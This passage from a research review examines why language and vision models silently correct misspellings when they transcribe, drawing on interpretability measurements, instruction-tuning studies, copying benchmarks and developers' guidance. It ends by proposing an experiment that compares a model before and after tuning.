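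These numbers are also invented, and the formula describes the model's behavior, not the steps inside the network. It is still useful because it predicts that models will correct more when the image is poor and when the context is more predictable. The results for the misspelled signs described earlier fit both predictions. Blurring the word more than doubled GPT-5.5's correction rate, and covering the surroundings lowered the rate for all four models in that test.

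### Inside one small model

Lee and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B to find where the correction happens. The language part of this model has 36 layers, and each layer transforms the lists of numbers it receives from the previous one. They used the single-word test described earlier, with one word from each of 500 English pages, and compared each intact word with its scrambled, random and look-alike versions.

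They took two measurements at intervals through the network, just before the model began its answer. The first was attention, roughly the weight the model gave to the part of the image containing the word. The second was cosine similarity, which compared the model's internal numbers for the altered word with those for the correct spelling. It is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

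Scrambling a word raised the attention to it at most layers, to 2.14 times the normal level at layer 4 and 1.93 times at layer 32, but attention fell below normal at layer 12. The similarity scores stayed above 0.999 through layer 12 and then dropped, averaging 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alike letters and 0.32 for random letters at the last layer. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of those with look-alike letters and none of the random strings, which don't resemble any word.

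Lee and colleagues then divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by their similarity at the last layer:

| Group | Average similarity | Words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the correct word | 0.34 | 0 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0 |
| Third | 0.55 | 1 |
| Most similar | 0.73 | 19 |

The paper gives the rate in the last group as 4.66%, but that divides the group's 19 restored words by all 409 scrambled words. Each group has only about 102 words, so the model restored about 19% of the most similar ones.

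The model restored 18 of the 208 words with four to six letters, 2 of the 63 with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Lee and colleagues call this a sharp cutoff, but 20 restored words are too few to distinguish a cutoff from a gradual decline. Length may also matter mainly because scrambling changes short words less. It left the first and last letters in place, so only three letters of a five-letter word could move. If resemblance to the correct word matters most, models should correct typos with one wrong letter most often, which fits the very low scores in CHAOS-Bench.

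Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but doesn't act on it, and that the similarity of the internal numbers, not the attention, determines whether it rewrites the word. Their measurements don't establish this. The network's next token is settled in the last layer, so if the model is about to output "problem" for both "prbolem" and "problem", its internal numbers there will be similar for that reason alone. The similarity could therefore be a result of the correction. To show that it is a cause, researchers would have to change the numbers at an earlier layer and see whether the output changed.

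The attention figures don't rule out a role for attention either. Average attention to the word was about a quarter lower in the most similar group than in the least similar one. This is what one would expect if models correct words more often when they attend to them less, though the paper treats it as evidence against a role for attention.

The experiment shows that the altered letters affect the model's processing well before it answers. It can't show whether the model's tendency to produce the correct word came from ordinary language training or from later tuning, because a model that answers questions like these has already had both.

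### Modernized editions in the training text

The language prior depends on a model's training text, which may contain old works mostly in modernized spelling. Levchenko makes this argument for Russian. The reprints mentioned earlier use modern spelling, and the Russian National Corpus, a large collection of texts for linguists, also converts old texts to it. A model trained on digital text has therefore been trained on Tolstoy's novels almost entirely in the new spelling, which Tolstoy never used.

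Levchenko suggests that a model's early layers may correctly represent the period a text comes from, and that the last layers then override this because modern spellings are much more common in the training data. Nobody has tested this. Levchenko also acknowledges that the link to the training data is partly an inference, because the companies don't let outsiders examine that data.

In Levchenko's results, the models usually kept ѣ even though modern editions always replace it with е. Frequency alone doesn't explain this, but the formula can, because the two letters look very different and so the image evidence is strong. The formula also fits the frequent loss of ї, which is much closer in shape to і, although some of those losses may be plain misreadings.

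The medieval letters that some models inserted are harder to explain by frequency, since ѧ must be far rarer than я in any large collection of Russian text. But a letter's probability depends on context, so once the prompt or the page suggests "Old Russian", what matters is how common the letter is in text that looks old. Levchenko thinks the models then fall back on the most distinctive archaic features in their training data, which is plausible. Researchers could check this with a model whose training text is public, by counting how often the same passages appear in old and modern spelling.

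### What instruction tuning rewards

The other explanation is the later training meant to make a model helpful. Developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on example answers that people have written, then often on people's ratings of competing answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), who have worked with the people who write such examples, report in *Inverse IFEval* that the writers aim for correct, readable answers in a standard format, and that the examples seldom include requests for deliberate typing errors.

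Ratings could have a similar effect on transcripts. A rater who compares two transcripts without checking the image closely will probably prefer the one with "Friday" to the one with "Firday". Training on many such judgments would make the model more likely to write the standard spelling, even where it can read the letters well.

Training to be helpful could cause silent correction without adding a separate correcting step to the model. Instruction tuning changes the same next-token probabilities that the model learned from ordinary text, so training that favors tidy answers would strengthen the model's preference for standard words. To separate the two causes, one would need to know how much of that preference the model already had before tuning.

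### Developers' guidance on literal requests

Two developers have published guidance on how their models should interpret requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for a smoother essay probably doesn't want its content changed. When asked to fix one bug, Claude should point out any others it notices "but not necessarily fix" them.

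The example about bugs suggests that Claude should keep "Firday" in a transcript and perhaps mention the error in a note. But according to the document, Claude should also respect standards that users may not think to state, and those differ from one user to another. A genealogist would expect every name exactly as written, while an office worker converting a memo might expect the typos to be corrected.

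OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly states that models should respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. Its example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers and questions with false premises.

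Neither company's rule encourages silent correction, and a change that the user doesn't know about fits badly with both. But both rules require the model to estimate what the user wants, and a request only to extract the text gives it little information. The documents also describe goals that both companies acknowledge their models don't always meet. The documents don't help explain the behavior of the Qwen models that researchers have tested most, because Alibaba develops those.

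### Asking for deliberate typos

*Inverse IFEval* is a test of whether models can follow instructions that go against what they learned in tuning. One of its eight categories asks for intentional mistakes. In the published example, the model must explain in three sentences why people stop at red lights, with one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Another AI model grades the answers. There are 43 such questions in English and the same number in Chinese. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

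| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high setting | 88.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5, high setting | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning on | 83.7 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 47.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 14.0 | 8.5 |

The standard version of Qwen3-30B followed the instruction in about one in seven English cases and one in twelve Chinese cases. The researchers blame "cognitive inertia" from tuning, meaning that the models stick to the patterns of their training answers when the instruction calls for something else.

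The scores are weak evidence for that explanation. All the models in the table are instruction-tuned, including the ones that did best, so the test can't show what tuning changed. Many failures may also be counting errors rather than resistance to misspelling, as when a model puts two typos in a sentence instead of three.

The large gain from reasoning supports the same conclusion, because planning helps a model invent a set number of typos. Reasoning didn't help in the same way with the misspelled signs. Inventing typos and copying one from a picture are evidently different skills, and a model could be good at only one of them. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

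### Copying text without an image

A model that copies typed text cannot misread letters, so any mistakes must have another cause. Researchers have found such mistakes, but most happen because the model loses its place in the text, not because it corrects the text.

In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens made from shuffled Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. Both completion models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models made mistakes. These almost always began at a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph with different words after it. The models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

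The researchers trace this to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat whatever followed it. In "the ship left the port", a model that has just written "the" could continue with "ship" or "port". Medieval scribes made a similar mistake when their eyes jumped from one occurrence of a word to another. The result is usually a missing or repeated passage, which is a serious error but unrelated to spelling.

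*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that much stronger models have the same weakness. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to copy many strings of two symbols, such as zeros and ones, and their accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. The paper attributes this to the way models keep track of position, which makes it easier to match nearby text than to find the corresponding place in the source.

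One of their experiments helps distinguish copying errors made when a model loses its place from those made when it corrects the text. They repeated a short block of symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some of the symbols at random, which resembles adding typos to a regular pattern. If the models had tended to repair the pattern, more changes should have led to more failed copies. Instead, accuracy went up, apparently because the irregularities made it easier for the models to keep their place.

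Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, studied requests to reproduce a passage from a longer document, such as a contract clause or a piece of code. Three small models produced an exact copy only 52% of the time on average. Sometimes they ran past the end of the passage, and sometimes they replaced a token in the middle of it with another plausible one, which is closer to silent correction. At each step, the researchers compared the model's score for the next token in the source with its score for the strongest alternative:

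margin = score of the source token − score of its strongest rival

The margin is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. If "theme" and "them" were single tokens with odds of 1 to 4, the margin would be ln(1/4), or about −1.4, and the model would type "them". Correct copies usually had large positive margins, while errors had margins close to zero. A small increase in the margin would have prevented many of the errors.

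The team's program, CopyGen, provides that push. Once the output starts to match the source, CopyGen proposes the next stretch of source text, adjusts the margins by a small learned amount and accepts tokens until one falls below the threshold. This raised the average share of exact copies from 52% to 70%, and from 55% to 88% on random strings that resemble encryption keys. Training the models on the task helped more, raising the average to 91%, and adding CopyGen raised it to 95%.

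At least one substitution moved away from standard text. Within a random string, a model changed "IPv" to "Ipv", although "IPv" is the familiar form, as in IPv6. CopyGen wouldn't help directly with a scanned page, because it needs the source as text, and an archive is still trying to get a literal text of the page.

None of these teams tested spelling errors in ordinary prose, so their results don't show how often a model would correct "Firday" in a typed letter. The results do show that models can copy badly without an image and, in the Lorem Ipsum test, without instruction tuning.

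### Results that favor one explanation

The false equations described earlier are a more useful comparison, because the open models corrected far fewer of them in typed text than in handwriting. If tuning had taught the models to fix wrong sums for the user, they should have fixed the typed ones too. The models seem to have relied on the language prior only when the image left some doubt about what was written. The comparison is imperfect, because a sum is not a spelling and tuning may have taught models to treat photographs and typed text differently.

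Some of the changes are also useless. Mistral OCR repeatedly turned the place name "Portapique" into "Portuguese", and GPT-4o put medieval letters into eighteenth-century books. A rater would have little reason to reward either change, but a system that favors familiar words or letter patterns might well make both.

Models built only for OCR also correct misspelled words, which suggests that training to be helpful isn't necessary for this behavior. LightOnOCR-2 doesn't receive a prompt, so it can't be interpreting a request too liberally. But the developers of LightOnOCR-2 or similar models may have started from an instruction-tuned model or trained on another model's transcripts, and either could pass on the tendency to correct. Lee and colleagues describe these systems only as trained or fine-tuned to extract text from documents, so their results can't rule this out. They also assume, without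 measuring it, that the specialized models have weaker language priors than general ones.

A learned habit of editing explains the paraphrases in the DAISY test better than the language prior does, since a model is unlikely to misread "reading" as "hearing" in clear print. But the paraphrases came from a tool with a separate editing step, so they are weak evidence about models that are only asked to transcribe.

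The language prior is therefore the better-supported cause, at least for the small open models that researchers have studied most closely. Instruction tuning may add to the prior's effect, but these results don't show by how much.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

The most direct test would give the same misspelled pages to a VLM before and after instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues tested only finished models. *Inverse IFEval* reports no results for untuned models, and Veitsman and colleagues tested both tuned and untuned models but without images or misspellings. Without such a comparison, the helpfulness explanation remains an inference from how developers train their models.

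A fair comparison would take some care, because an untuned model may not follow a request to transcribe a page. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring probabilities instead of collecting transcripts. They would give each version the page image and an exact transcript up to the misspelled word, and then calculate:

preference for correcting = log [P(them | image, text so far) / P(theme | image, text so far)]

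The calculation should include the space after each word, since "theme" begins with "them". A positive result means the model is more likely to correct the word than to copy it.

Repeating the measurement with the misspelled word covered would show how much of the preference for correcting comes from the rest of the page. The difference between the results with the word visible and covered is the effect of the printed letters. If the preference is the same before and after tuning, the language prior from the earlier training is enough to explain it, but if it is stronger after tuning, tuning has made the problem worse.

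Later training may also change how well a model reads images, which could make the results misleading. The researchers should therefore have the versions from before and after this training read random strings of letters, which contain nothing to correct. If the tuned version reads those strings at least as well but gives less weight to the letters of a misspelled word, it has probably learned to correct spelling.

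Researchers could then add an instruction to transcribe verbatim to the tuned model's prompt. If tuning had taught the model to tidy text for users, the instruction should bring its preference for correcting back to about the untuned model's level. Any preference that remained would more likely come from the language prior, and better image reading or training on exact copies would be more promising than changing the prompt again.
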